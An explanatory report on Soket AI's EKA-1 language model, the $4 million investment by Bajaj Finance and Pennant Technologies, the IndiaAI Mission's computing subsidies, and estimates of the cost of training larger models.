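# Soket AI's $4 million investment from Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies (November 2026)

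## What is Soket AI, and what is it trying to build?

Soket AI is a Bengaluru company that trains large language models with support from the Indian government. On 18 November 2026, Bajaj Finance, one of India's largest consumer lenders, and Pennant Technologies, which sells lending software to banks, announced that they had each invested about $2 million in Soket. Thirteen days later, Soket announced a $27 million seed round led by the government's IndiaAI Mission, with both firms among the investors. The same day, it released its model EKA-1 for anyone to download.

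Bajaj Finance invested through Bajaj Finserv Intelligence, its group's applied research programme. Business Standard's *Bajaj Finserv Intelligence, Pennant back AI startup Soket AI with $4 mn* (2026) reports that both investors spoke of AI that a financial firm can run while keeping control of its own data. Soket contributes a model to that plan and the ability to train more.

### How a language model comes about

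A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The customer repaid the", it assigns a high probability to "loan" and a very low one to "giraffe". It picks a continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again, repeating this hundreds of times to write a letter to a borrower or a working computer program.

The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. A model might read "repayment" as "repay" followed by "ment". Developers measure training text in tokens, and the cost of running a model rises with the number it processes. This matters in India because vocabularies designed around English split Indian languages into many short pieces. According to the *EKA-1 Technical Report*, Soket AI's own account of its model, the same request can take several times as many tokens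 in an Indian language as in English.

Parameters are the numbers that the program adjusts as it learns. For example, a formula that predicts the price of a flat as a fixed sum plus a rate per square metre has two parameters, the sum and the rate, and fitting it to past sales means finding good values for both. EKA-1 has 26.3 billion parameters. It is a sparse model, meaning it uses only some of them, about 3.6 billion, for each token, so it needs less computation than its full size would suggest. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) cautioned that neither the parameter count nor the volume of training text establishes how good a model's answers are.

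Training begins with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of raw text. The training software repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Assam?", it may add another quiz question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model further on example answers, such as "Dispur" for that question. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. When Soket wrote its technical report, it had completed EKA-1's fine-tuning but not its reinforcement learning.

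Because pretraining is so expensive, a developer does it once and adapts the resulting model to many uses. This is why it is called a foundation model, the term the Indian government uses for the models it supports. When a developer publishes open weights, anyone can download the model's learned parameters and run it without further help. A bank, for example, could download EKA-1 to its own server and run it without an internet connection. Soket released the finished model and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, but releasing open weights does not necessarily mean releasing the training data.

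An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and acting on the results. For example, an agent asked whether a borrower is in arrears might request the account statement from a database, write a short program to add up the payments, run it and report the shortfall. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called a harness, queries the database, runs the program and controls when the agent stops. Soket has published its own harness, Loop, for long-running tasks.

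### From smart cities to Pragna-1B

Soket AI is the everyday name of Soket Labs Technology and Research Private Limited, which IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) names as the developer of EKA-1. Abhishek Upperwal, now its chief executive, started the company in 2019 to build a decentralised data exchange for smart cities, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions*. He had worked with the urban affairs ministry on its Smart Cities project and had a master's degree from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he specialised in high-performance computing and distributed systems. That training was useful later because large language models are trained on many processors at once. The company changed course after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India. It then declared a goal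 of "ethical AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities across the board) and planned to start with small language models.

Sources differ on who founded Soket. Analytics India Magazine named only Upperwal, while VCCircle's *Isomorph, Soket AI pocket early-stage funding* (2026) lists Upperwal and Mayank Singh. Singh is a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Gandhinagar, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser thanked him for his comments on a government white paper about AI. Macgence, a data supplier that took part in Soket's model-building programme, named him among the contributing academic experts in *Project EKA*, an early description of the programme.

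The main result of the company's turn to AI was Pragna-1B, a model with 1.25 billion parameters that handles Hindi, Gujarati, Bangla and English. Soket launched it with Google Cloud in 2024, according to Businessworld. The team had first taken TinyLlama, a small open model that works well in English, and trained it further on Indian text. Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine that this worked less well for Indian languages than he had expected, so the team pretrained a model from scratch with a similar design. The work took six months, including experiments, and the training itself used 150 billion tokens and close to 8,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips.

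Training text was scarce, so Soket translated 6.3 million Wikipedia articles into six Indian languages. A separate article in Analytics India Magazine puts the collection at 44.1 million articles, which would be 6.3 million in each of seven languages if the English originals are included. Upperwal also had the team train a separate tokenizer for each language and then merge them, because one trained on mixed text compresses the dominant language well and the others badly.

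Pragna-1B's information page, Soket AI Labs' *pragna-1b*, reports Hindi scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Pragna averaged 0.30, the same as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and below the 0.35 of OpenHathi, a Hindi model of about Llama 2's size from the rival Indian company Sarvam AI. Matching a model more than five times its size was respectable. But the questions generally offer four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and neither Pragna nor Llama 2 scored far above that. At the time, Upperwal called it "absolutely critical" to keep the company's models small.

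### The undertaking of 2025

A year later, Soket promised to build a model about a hundred times larger. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced that the IndiaAI Mission had chosen Soket, Gnani AI and Gan AI to build Indian foundation models. Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) dates the announcement to 30 May 2025. The Mission, a programme under his ministry (MeitY), funds computing power and model builders. It had already picked Sarvam AI in April, and the government had 506 proposals in hand when it added the other three.

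The official announcement, reproduced by the government's e-governance agency (NeGD, 2025), committed Soket to building "India's first open-source 120 billion parameter foundation model". The model was meant to suit the country's many languages and serve defence, healthcare and education. Soket had proposed to train it on 2 trillion tokens, according to Teluguz's *IndiaAI Mission Backs Indigenous Startups to Build Foundational AI Models*. Inc42's *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* reported that Soket would launch a 7 billion parameter model within six months and a first version of the 120 billion parameter model within twelve.

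Upperwal told Inc42 that he expected the government to provide processors, but that a separate request for ₹14.5 crore (145 million rupees, then about $1.7 million) to collect and clean training data was uncertain. CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that Soket had spent two years looking for venture capital to build foundation models, but most investors preferred companies that build applications. It also says that Soket has a team of 20 and works with organisations in defence, banking and financial technology, but has no paying customers yet.

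### What Soket has delivered

MeitY unveiled EKA-1 on 3 November 2026, seventeen months after the selection, alongside two much smaller models from another company, ZenteiQ. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, stressed that organisations could run all three on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) also reported that he said the models were accessible through AIKosh, a government platform for sharing AI resources. Bajaj and Pennant announced their $4 million investment on 18 November, before most outsiders could examine EKA-1 on their own machines. Soket launched the open-weight version on 1 December, the day it announced the $27 million round, according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026).

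EKA is Sanskrit for "one", and EKA-1 is the first model of Project EKA, Soket's name for all its work on foundation models. The 7-billion-parameter model in the 2025 timetable therefore probably never came out under the project. Soket now says Project EKA concentrates on mathematics, code and reasoning, fields where, as Business Standard put it, "a wrong answer has a cost". Mathematics and code also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can automatically check a numerical answer or run code and score the result. The project aims to cover more than 100 languages and eventually to build models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters.

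Webindia123 reported that EKA-1 already supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, in addition to programming languages. But according to Soket AI's technical report, the training text covers 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages, so the total passes 100 only if programming languages are counted. The narrower description that IANS carried, English and all 22 scheduled languages (those listed in the Indian constitution), fits the technical report better.

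Some claims about EKA-1 as an agent also seem overstated. Business Standard described it as the first model of its kind that can complete tasks as well as answer questions. But Soket writes at the start of its technical report that language models increasingly work as agents, and it has delayed publishing its own agent results until reinforcement learning is finished.

Measured by total parameters, EKA-1 is a little over a fifth of what Soket undertook to build. Parameters are only half of the effort in a training run, however, and Soket used far more text than it had proposed: 6.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, against 2 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at six operations for every active parameter and every token. For EKA-1 that gives

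6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

A model with 120 billion parameters, all of them active, would have needed 6 × 120 billion × 2 trillion operations, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴, ten times as many as EKA-1 took. If Soket had made the large model as sparse as EKA-1, with about 14 per cent of its parameters active, it would have needed roughly 2 × 10²³, less than one and a half times what EKA-1 took. EKA-1 is late and smaller than the planned model, but the 2025 announcement didn't specify how sparse that model would be, so the shortfall in computation could be large or slight.

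The intended users have shifted as well. Healthcare and education were two of the three sectors in the 2025 announcement. Business Standard's December 2026 list omits both and names banking, financial services, cybersecurity, defence, information technology and legal services. In a statement carried by IANS, Upperwal called the model "specifically tailored" to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity. That is much closer to what a lender would pay for than the multilingual public-service model originally planned.

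Soket's closest thing to an explanation for EKA-1's smaller size is that the model is a step towards a bigger one. Business Standard reported that the company is already using EKA-1 to train a much larger model for mathematics, code and advanced reasoning. The report did not say how, but a small model can help by, for instance, writing practice problems or filtering poor text out of the training data. This does not explain why Soket missed its date, though the uncertain cash and small team Upperwal had to work with in 2025 may help explain the delay.

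Soket still plans to release its 120-billion-parameter model. CFi.CN reports, without naming a source for the dates, that Soket plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, about eight to ten months later than the original timetable implied, and to attempt a trillion-parameter model in the second half of that year. That larger model would have about 38 times as many parameters as EKA-1. Soket is in talks with investors to raise more than $200 million in new funding.

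## Who invested the $4 million, and what do they get for it?

Bajaj Finance and Pennant Technologies each invested about $2 million in Soket in the same round. In return they get shares, and Pennant also gets an agreement to develop banking software with Soket. Neither had to become a shareholder to use EKA-1. According to CFi.CN, Soket released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets any company run and modify the model commercially for free. The investment can give them a share of Soket's future value and a closer working relationship with the people who will train its next models.

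### A large lender and a small software firm

Bajaj Finance lends to consumers and businesses and takes deposits, but Indian regulation classes it as a non-banking financial company. Its parent, Bajaj Finserv, owned 51.32% of it in March 2026, according to Bajaj Finance's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Bajaj Finance's *Management Discussion and Analysis* reports 119 million customers and a profit of ₹19,332 crore, or about $2.1 billion, for the year to March 2026 (a crore is 10 million).

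Two million dollars is roughly ₹19 crore at about ₹93 to the dollar, the rate implied in late November by VCCircle's *Gaja Capital leads Series B funding in industrial AI startup Ripik.ai* (2026). Bajaj Finance earns that much in less than nine hours and spends that much on information technology in about a week.

Pennant, a Hyderabad company founded in 2005, sells software that manages loans from application to final repayment, including collecting from borrowers who fall behind. It has more than 40 clients, including banks and housing lenders. In the year to March 2026 it earned a profit of ₹42 crore on revenue of ₹171 crore, so its $2 million investment was about 44% of a year's profit. If Soket failed, the loss would be significant for Pennant but negligible for Bajaj Finance.

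### Bajaj Finance's stake in Pennant

Bajaj Finance owns a little over a quarter of Pennant, which Business Standard called its "investee company" when reporting the Soket deal. In October 2023, Bajaj Finance agreed to buy up to 26% of Pennant for about ₹267.5 crore in cash (then about $32 million) to strengthen its "technology roadmap", according to its *Intimation under Regulation 30 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2023), a letter to the stock exchanges.

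The purchase took longer than planned because some conditions were still unmet at the end of 2023. An earlier edition of Bajaj Finance's *Management Discussion and Analysis* dates it to 19 January 2024 and puts the stake at 26.53% on a fully diluted basis, meaning the percentage Bajaj Finance would hold if all convertible securities became ordinary shares. The company's *Directors' Report* gives the same figure for 31 March 2026.

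Bajaj Finance classes Pennant as an associate, a company over which it has significant influence but not control. Indian company law requires three quarters of the votes to pass a special resolution, which a company needs for steps such as changing its articles of association. Once its preference shares converted, Bajaj Finance could block such a resolution on its own.

Bajaj Finance is also a very large customer of Pennant. Pennant's *Bajaj Finance Transitions Core Lending System to Pennant’s New-Age, Cloud-Based System* (2025) announced that the lender had moved its entire loan portfolio, more than 50 million loans of at least 27 types, to Pennant's platform. Replacing the platform would be slow and risky, so Bajaj Finance has a direct interest in what Pennant adds to it. If Pennant builds a good collections agent with Soket, Bajaj Finance is an obvious first buyer.

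Bajaj Finance owns 26.53% of Pennant, so the deal is weaker evidence of Soket's quality than investments from two unconnected companies would be. Through that stake, Bajaj Finance indirectly bears about $530,000 of Pennant's $2 million. Including its own $2 million, it has an economic interest in roughly 63% of the $4 million.

Pennant's decision was still partly its own. Its other shareholders own nearly three quarters of the company and would bear most of any loss on the investment. It also has dozens of other clients who might want AI they can run themselves. But neither firm has said which of them found Soket first, or whether they examined its technology separately. The investment is best understood as Bajaj Finance's decision, supported by Pennant, a supplier that had commercial reasons to join and a good deal of its own money at stake.

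### What is Bajaj Finserv Intelligence?

Bajaj Finserv Intelligence, or Finserv Intelligence, is a programme shared by the whole Bajaj Finserv group. The group's companies make the programme's investments, so Bajaj Finance itself presumably owns the Soket shares. The programme combines stakes in start-ups with academic research and the work of in-house specialists. According to Bajaj Finserv's *Finserv Intelligence*, it has five to ten years to produce results.

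Bajaj Finserv launched Finserv Intelligence on 29 May 2026, less than six months before the Soket deal. It promised to invest ₹1,500 crore to ₹2,000 crore (about $160 million to $215 million) in young companies over five years, according to a press release published by Tribune as *Bajaj Finserv launches ‘Finserv Intelligence’ to back India’s AI & deep-tech research* (2026). The companies could be at any stage from a seed round (usually the first substantial sale of shares to outsiders) to Series B (usually the third). Soket's $2 million is about 1% of that budget.

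The group also has other ways to get a specialised language model. Bajaj Finserv set up a joint research centre with IIT Bombay, whose agenda includes voice AI and small language models for Indian banking, financial services and insurance, which overlaps a good deal with what Soket now offers. VCCircle's *Bajaj Finserv Ventures invests in Kapture CX ahead of AI fund launch* (2026) reported in June that Bajaj Finserv Ventures, another arm of the group, led a $10 million round in Kapture CX, which sells AI software to businesses. With several such projects under way, the group can tolerate the failure of some of them.

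At the launch, Rajeev Jain, the head of Bajaj Finance, offered founders mentoring, direct contact with the group's leaders and "committed follow-on investment", meaning more money in later rounds, besides the initial capital. For a company with a team of 20, access to one of India's largest lenders could be worth more than the money itself. But the follow-on investment is limited. Soket hopes to raise more than $200 million next, about as much as the programme plans to spend on all its start-ups in five years.

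### The reasons the investors gave

Sanjiv Bajaj, who chairs Bajaj Finserv, presented the investment partly as a contribution to the country. He spoke of strengthening India's "sovereign AI capabilities" and building products for India and the world. He and the other investors use "sovereign" to mean a model that an Indian company builds and controls. The word does not cover the processors, since Indian developers train on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

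Jain made a more commercial case, arguing that Soket's efficient models could make advanced AI affordable for financial services. He expects the next phase of AI to depend on "outcomes delivered at sustainable cost". He also wants to run the models on Bajaj Finance's own infrastructure, with full control over the data. Small savings per loan add up for Bajaj Finance, which booked 52 million new loans in the year to March 2026. Saving one rupee on each would be worth about ₹5 crore a year, more than a quarter of what it paid for its Soket shares.

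Pennant gave its reasons in a press release, which Business Standard published as *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026) with a note that none of its journalists had worked on it. Pradeep Varma, Pennant's founder and managing director, said the company was building AI agents into its banking platform so that regulated institutions could use them while keeping control of their data and decisions. Rama Raju, its founder and chief executive, said there was a "clear need" for locally built models that such institutions could run on their own machines and govern by their own policies.

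Jain and Raju both wanted models that run on a lender's own machines, while Varma spoke only about control over data and decisions. None of the four men said EKA-1 was more accurate than other models, and none gave a test result or estimated the savings. Jain's argument about cost is the easiest to check later, because Bajaj Finance could run EKA-1 and a rival open model on the same loan files and compare their errors and costs.

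### What Pennant and Soket agreed to do together

Pennant and Soket said they would work together to develop and evaluate Soket's models, agent harness and inference runtime. An inference runtime is the software that loads a trained model onto processors and produces its answers. It has a large effect on running costs because a well-designed one can serve more users at once on the same machine. Pennant wants to use this technology in its banking agents, document processing and "collections intelligence", which helps lenders decide which overdue borrowers to contact and how.

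The two companies also "intend to" develop language models specifically for banking, along with agents for five kinds of work:

- know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a lender confirms who an applicant is
- onboarding, the steps that turn an applicant into a customer
- collections
- compliance with regulations
- fraud detection.

The companies said they "will collaborate" on Soket's existing technology, but said only that they intend to build the banking models, which is a weaker commitment. They announced no dates, budget or staff numbers for either part of the agreement.

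Evaluation may be the most useful part for Soket. Public tests of language models are mostly exam questions and programming puzzles. Pennant knows what goes wrong in real loan files, such as a surname spelled differently on two documents or a bank statement with a missing page. If it turns these problems into tests, Soket can find its model's failures before a bank does. Pennant's clients also give Soket a way to reach lenders that a small research company would struggle to approach alone.

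Bajaj Finance was less specific and named no product. It expects the partnership to help with applied research, business applications and "capability building", and to combine its knowledge of finance with Soket's knowledge of models. Its loans already run on Pennant's platform, so it may be counting on Pennant to turn Soket's research into something it can use.

### How does a strategic investment work?

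Pennant's release described both investments as strategic. A strategic investor wants something for its own business as well as a profit on its shares, and may accept a poor return on the shares to get it. A purely financial investor, such as a venture capital fund, buys shares to sell them later at a higher price.

For example, suppose Soket's shares never rise in value, but a model it adapts for lending saves Bajaj Finance ₹10 crore a year. Bajaj Finance would recover its ₹19 crore in about two years, while a fund with the same shares would have made nothing. But the savings count as a return on the investment only if they would not have happened without it. If Bajaj Finance could have downloaded the same model for free, the ₹10 crore is a benefit of open weights, not of owning the shares. The strategic case depends on the investors getting Soket to do work that it would otherwise have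 done later, less well or not at all.

The investors face risks besides losing the $4 million. Open models improve quickly, and a company that owns part of a supplier can be slow to admit that a competitor has something better. Soket may also change direction again, as it did when it moved from smart cities to small language models and then to a large model for mathematics and code. A shareholder with a small stake could do little to stop it.

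Soket's main risk is that it becomes, in effect, a software department for one lender. A rival of Bajaj Finance might hesitate to give Soket its loan files to adapt a model, for fear that the results would help Bajaj Finance. Open weights reduce this problem because the rival can adapt EKA-1 itself without telling anyone, but Soket would then earn nothing from it. Work on collections agents would also take time from a team that is already late with its 120-billion-parameter model. And if Bajaj Finance declined to invest again, other investors might see that as a bad sign, because it is the shareholder best placed to judge the product.

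Pennant's record is somewhat encouraging. Its revenue grew from ₹74 crore in the year to March 2023, before Bajaj Finance bought in, to ₹171 crore three years later, and it still sells to other lenders. Bajaj Finance also owns 41.5% of another technology supplier, Snapwork, which developed its customer app. But Pennant and Snapwork were already selling finished software when Bajaj Finance reported these figures, while Soket is still developing its product.

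### Is the $4 million part of the $27 million?

The $4 million was probably part of Soket's $27 million round, though neither the investors nor Soket have said so. Soket's press release on the round, summarised in Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026), listed Bajaj Finance and Pennant among the participants, along with the startup investors Finvolve and India Accelerator. Business Standard and VCCircle gave the same list. None of these reports said how much each investor contributed.

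Most likely, Bajaj Finance and Pennant announced their part of the round early, and Soket announced the whole round when it released its weights. The two firms could instead have invested $4 million in one round in November and joined another less than two weeks later. Companies do sometimes raise money in quick succession, but Soket would have had good reason to mention a second investment from the same backers.

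CFi.CN's breakdown of the round is consistent with this reading. It reported that about $21 million came as government-backed computing power and storage, and $6 million came from private investors including Bajaj Finserv. The $4 million fits within that $6 million, leaving about $2 million from other private investors. CFi.CN did not name its source, and no other outlet has published the same split, so the figures need some caution.

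If the $4 million belongs to the round, it makes up about 15% of the total and, if CFi.CN's figures are right, two thirds of the private money. Soket can't pay salaries with computing time, so Bajaj Finance and Pennant may have contributed most of the money it can spend as it chooses. Adding the two announcements together to get $31 million would probably count the same $4 million twice.

Soket may have raised money before. Signalbase, a site that tracks company funding, reported in an undated item that "Soket AI Labs" had secured $2.2 million to pursue ethical artificial general intelligence. The name and goal match those Soket used earlier, but the report is weak evidence.

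### The terms that remain private

Neither investor has disclosed what percentage of Soket it owns or the valuation at which it bought. The percentage depends on Soket's value after the investment. An investment of $2 million would have bought 10% of the company if it was then worth $20 million, or 2% if it was worth $100 million. The size of the round limits the possible percentage only if the government also received shares for its support. In that case, Soket must have been worth more than $27 million, so each $2 million bought less than 7.4%.

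Bajaj Finance announced only the amount of the Soket investment, but it has disclosed more about other deals. For Pennant, it gave the price, the maximum stake and three years of the company's turnover. It also disclosed that it had bought 12% of Protectt.ai, a cybersecurity company, for up to ₹66 crore, which implies a valuation of about ₹550 crore.

The announcements don't mention a board seat, which would give an investor a regular say in Soket's plans, or a right to invest in later rounds, which would let an investor keep its percentage as Soket sold new shares. They also don't mention exclusivity, so as far as the public terms go, Soket can build models for other lenders and Pennant can use other companies' models in its platform.

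Neither investor announced a commitment to buy anything from Soket. On 1 December, two weeks after the deal, CFi.CN reported that the company still had no paying customers, so Bajaj Finance and Pennant were shareholders and research partners but not yet paying customers.

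## Who pays for the rest, and what does training such a model cost?

The Indian government pays for most of the rest, mainly by providing computing time. If CFi.CN's breakdown is right, its share of the $27 million round is about $21 million. EKA-1 probably needed only a small part of that. At the government's price for processors, the model's final training run cost about $0.8 million, less than half of what Bajaj Finance invested. That figure excludes experiments, data and salaries, and the larger models that Soket has promised would cost much more.

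### How the IndiaAI Mission supports model builders

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion) over five years. In a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government listed ₹4,563 crore for computing capacity, the largest item, ₹1,971 crore for an Innovation Centre, which supports the model builders, and ₹1,943 crore for financing start-ups. The government has since considered nearly doubling the mission's budget to about ₹20,000 crore, according to unnamed sources in Outlook Business' *How India’s ₹20,000 Crore AI Mission Could Be a Game Changer*.

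Private cloud companies own the graphics processors (GPUs) and rent them out through the Mission. These chips do many calculations at once and handle most of the work of training a model. MeitY opened the scheme on 30 January 2025 with more than 18,000 GPUs and invited proposals for foundation models the same day (*Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives*, 2025). By March 2026 the pool had grown to 38,231 GPUs and the Mission had approved 190 projects, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Yotta Data Services, one of the cloud companies, supplied the 896 GPUs that trained EKA-1, according to a Bangladeshi news report on the model's release (আহমেদ, 2026).

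The usual unit of training cost is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour. Under the Mission's ordinary terms, the government pays 40% of the rental price. If a cloud company charges ₹150 for a GPU-hour, for example, the start-up pays ₹90 and the government pays ₹60.

The government would cover the entire computing bill of companies building foundation models, according to unnamed sources in a 2025 report by the news site Moneycontrol, relayed in Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. The 40% rate would still apply to other work, such as running a finished model for customers.

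The Mission also helps with some other costs. In a statement that IANS carried in November 2026, the government said subsidised computing and support for "ancillary research expenses" had made EKA-1 possible. This support may include some of the ₹14.5 crore in cash that Upperwal requested in 2025, but the statement didn't include an amount.

The Mission has chosen 12 organisations to build foundation models. Soket was among the first four, and Aryan, in *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*, reported the choice of the other eight, including Fractal Analytics and BharatGen. The amounts vary widely:

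- BharatGen, a consortium that IIT Bombay leads, won ₹988 crore ($112 million), the largest award, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*.
- Sarvam AI has financial and computing support of ₹246.72 crore, about $27 million, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a paper from the government's press office.
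- Soket's $21 million comes to about ₹195 crore, roughly four fifths of Sarvam's support and a fifth of BharatGen's.

### Does the government get shares in return?

The government may get shares in Soket, but none of the reports on the round mentions this. They all describe most of the $27 million as government support. আহমেদ gave the same $21 million and $6 million split five days after CFi.CN, but both may have relied on the same source.

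A government can fund a company with a grant, for which the company owes nothing in return, or with an equity investment, for which the government receives shares straight away. A convertible investment starts as something like a loan and turns into shares later, usually at a price that depends on the next funding round.

Sarvam's case gives some evidence of which of these the Mission uses, but accounts differ. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that Sarvam got 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs and a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for a project costing ₹246.71 crore. That is 40%, the ordinary rate. But PIB counts the full ₹246.72 crore as support, and Moneycontrol's sources spoke of a 100% subsidy.

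These figures would be consistent if the government paid the whole bill, treating 40% as a grant and expecting shares or repayment for the other 60%. They would also be consistent if Sarvam was due to pay the 60% itself and PIB loosely described the project's full cost as support. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Soket's description of the deal suggests that the IndiaAI Mission received shares. The company called it a seed round led by the IndiaAI Mission, and a lead investor normally buys shares and negotiates their price. Start-ups don't usually count a pure subsidy as money raised. But Soket had an obvious reason to include the computing time even if it was a subsidy, since a $27 million round attracts more attention than a $6 million one.

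Whether the government's support is a grant or partly an investment affects how much of Soket Bajaj Finance and Pennant will own. If the government treats 60% of its $21 million, or $12.6 million, as a convertible investment, and it turns into shares when Soket is worth $200 million, the government would own about 6% of the company and every other shareholder's percentage would shrink slightly. If the whole amount is a grant, the two firms benefit from $21 million of computing time without giving up any ownership. In both cases, their $4 million supports a much larger research effort than it could pay for alone.

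### What did EKA-1's final run cost?

Soket AI reports that the final run used about 794,000 GPU-hours on 896 H100s. That works out to about 886 hours per GPU, or 37 days of continuous use.

The latest published price for an H100 under the Mission dates from 2025, when Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gave it as ₹92 an hour. The H100 costs more than most chips in the pool, for which siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* reported an average of ₹65. At ₹93 to the dollar, ₹92 is about $0.99, so the run cost

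794,000 × ₹92 ≈ ₹7.3 crore, or about $0.8 million.

This is the subsidised price, so it understates what the computing was worth. If a user pays ₹92 an hour after the ordinary 40% subsidy, the cloud company receives about ₹153 ($1.65) an hour. At that price the run cost about ₹12.2 crore ($1.3 million), including the subsidy.

The same run might have cost more outside India. Computing elsewhere cost $2.30 to $3 an hour, according to the ministry's early 2025 comparison, reported by Inc42. At those prices the run would cost $1.8 million to $2.4 million. Because the prices are almost two years old, a round range of $1 to $2 an hour is probably the most useful guide, giving an estimate of $0.8 million to $1.6 million.

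Even at $2 an hour, the final run accounts for less than 8% of the government's $21 million. The government's share may be the value of roughly a year's use of all the GPUs allotted to Soket. CFi.CN reported that the company has the use of 1,536 H100s, compared with the 896 that trained EKA-1. Running all 1,536 for a year would take about 13.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $22 million at the unsubsidised price of $1.65 each. The similar totals could be a coincidence, and Soket has not said how much of the allotment it has already used.

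### What does this estimate leave out?

The estimate covers only the run that produced the released model. Developers normally test many designs on smaller models first, and some large runs fail because of hardware faults or because the model stops improving. Soket's reference to a "final run" suggests that its 794,000 hours exclude this earlier work, which included training more than 200 candidate tokenizers. Each tokenizer is cheap to train compared with a language model, but experiments on the model itself can be expensive. If those experiments took as many GPU-hours as the final run, they would double the computing bill.

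Data is another large expense. Soket collected 13 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used in pretraining, and had to filter text in dozens of languages. Some of the text is synthetic, which takes GPU time to produce because a language model writes it. Upperwal's request for ₹14.5 crore to prepare data gives some idea of the cost, although he made it when Soket was planning the 120-billion-parameter model. That amount is about twice what EKA-1's final run cost at the Mission's price.

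Salaries probably also cost more than the final run. Soket has not published its payroll, but if its 20 people cost an average of ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees, or about $54,000) a year, the annual total would be ₹10 crore. Soket released the model well over a year after the government selected the company.

Soket also has to finish reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computing time because the model may attempt each task many times and generate thousands of tokens per attempt. In total, EKA-1 has probably cost several million dollars, though this is a rough guess made without Soket's accounts.

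### Why did the run take so many GPU-hours?

EKA-1's GPUs seem to have worked at only about 6% of their maximum speed. This estimate again uses the rule of six operations per active parameter and token. Assuming that the later stages added a trillion tokens to the 6.5 trillion of pretraining, the total is

6 × 3.6 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

The 794,000 GPU-hours equal about 2.9 billion GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged about 57 trillion useful operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Well-tuned runs of conventional models often reach 35% to 40% of the rated maximum.

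The number of tokens doesn't explain the gap. If the reported hours cover pretraining alone, the average falls to about 49 trillion operations per second, or 5%. If they also cover fine-tuning and extra tokens, the true figure would be somewhat higher, but fine-tuning usually uses too little text to make much difference.

Part of the explanation may be that the rule of thumb leaves out some calculations that grow with the length of the text, as well as the extra computation EKA-1 needed to learn to predict several tokens at once. Sparse models are also harder to run efficiently. Each token goes through only a few small parts of the model, and those parts may sit on different GPUs, which then spend time exchanging data instead of calculating.

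The 37 days may also include pauses and restarts. The team of 20 was training a new design at this scale for the first time and might not have had time to tune it thoroughly. Even raising the speed to 18% of the maximum would cut the computing cost of Soket's next model by two thirds.

### What would the larger models cost?

Soket plans a model with 120 billion parameters and then one with a trillion. It has not said how many parameters will be active or how much text it will train the models on, so any cost estimate depends on assumptions about both. The estimates below assume the same efficiency as EKA-1's final run and a price of $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows how long each run would take on all 1,536 of Soket's H100s.

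| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost of final run | Time on 1,536 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | 3.6 billion | 7.5 trillion | 0.8 million | $0.8–1.6 million | 3 weeks |
| 120 billion parameters, as sparse as EKA-1 | 16.4 billion | 7.5 trillion | 3.6 million | $3.6–7.2 million | 14 weeks |
| 1 trillion parameters, much sparser | 36 billion | 15 trillion | 16 million | $16–32 million | 14 months |
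| 1 trillion parameters, as sparse as EKA-1 | 137 billion | 15 trillion | 60 million | $60–120 million | 4½ years |

The model in the third row has ten times as many active parameters as EKA-1 and trains on twice as many tokens, so it would need 20 times as much computation. That is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 16 million GPU-hours.

The 120-billion-parameter model looks affordable. Its final training run would use between a sixth and a third of the government's $21 million, if Soket still has that much left. The planned date, the first quarter of 2027, is possible but tight. A 14-week run that started on 1 December would end in early March, leaving about three weeks for fine-tuning and tests. Soket may have started earlier, since Business Standard reported on 1 December that the company was already training a much larger model. But EKA-1's unfinished reinforcement learning may need some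 of the same GPUs.

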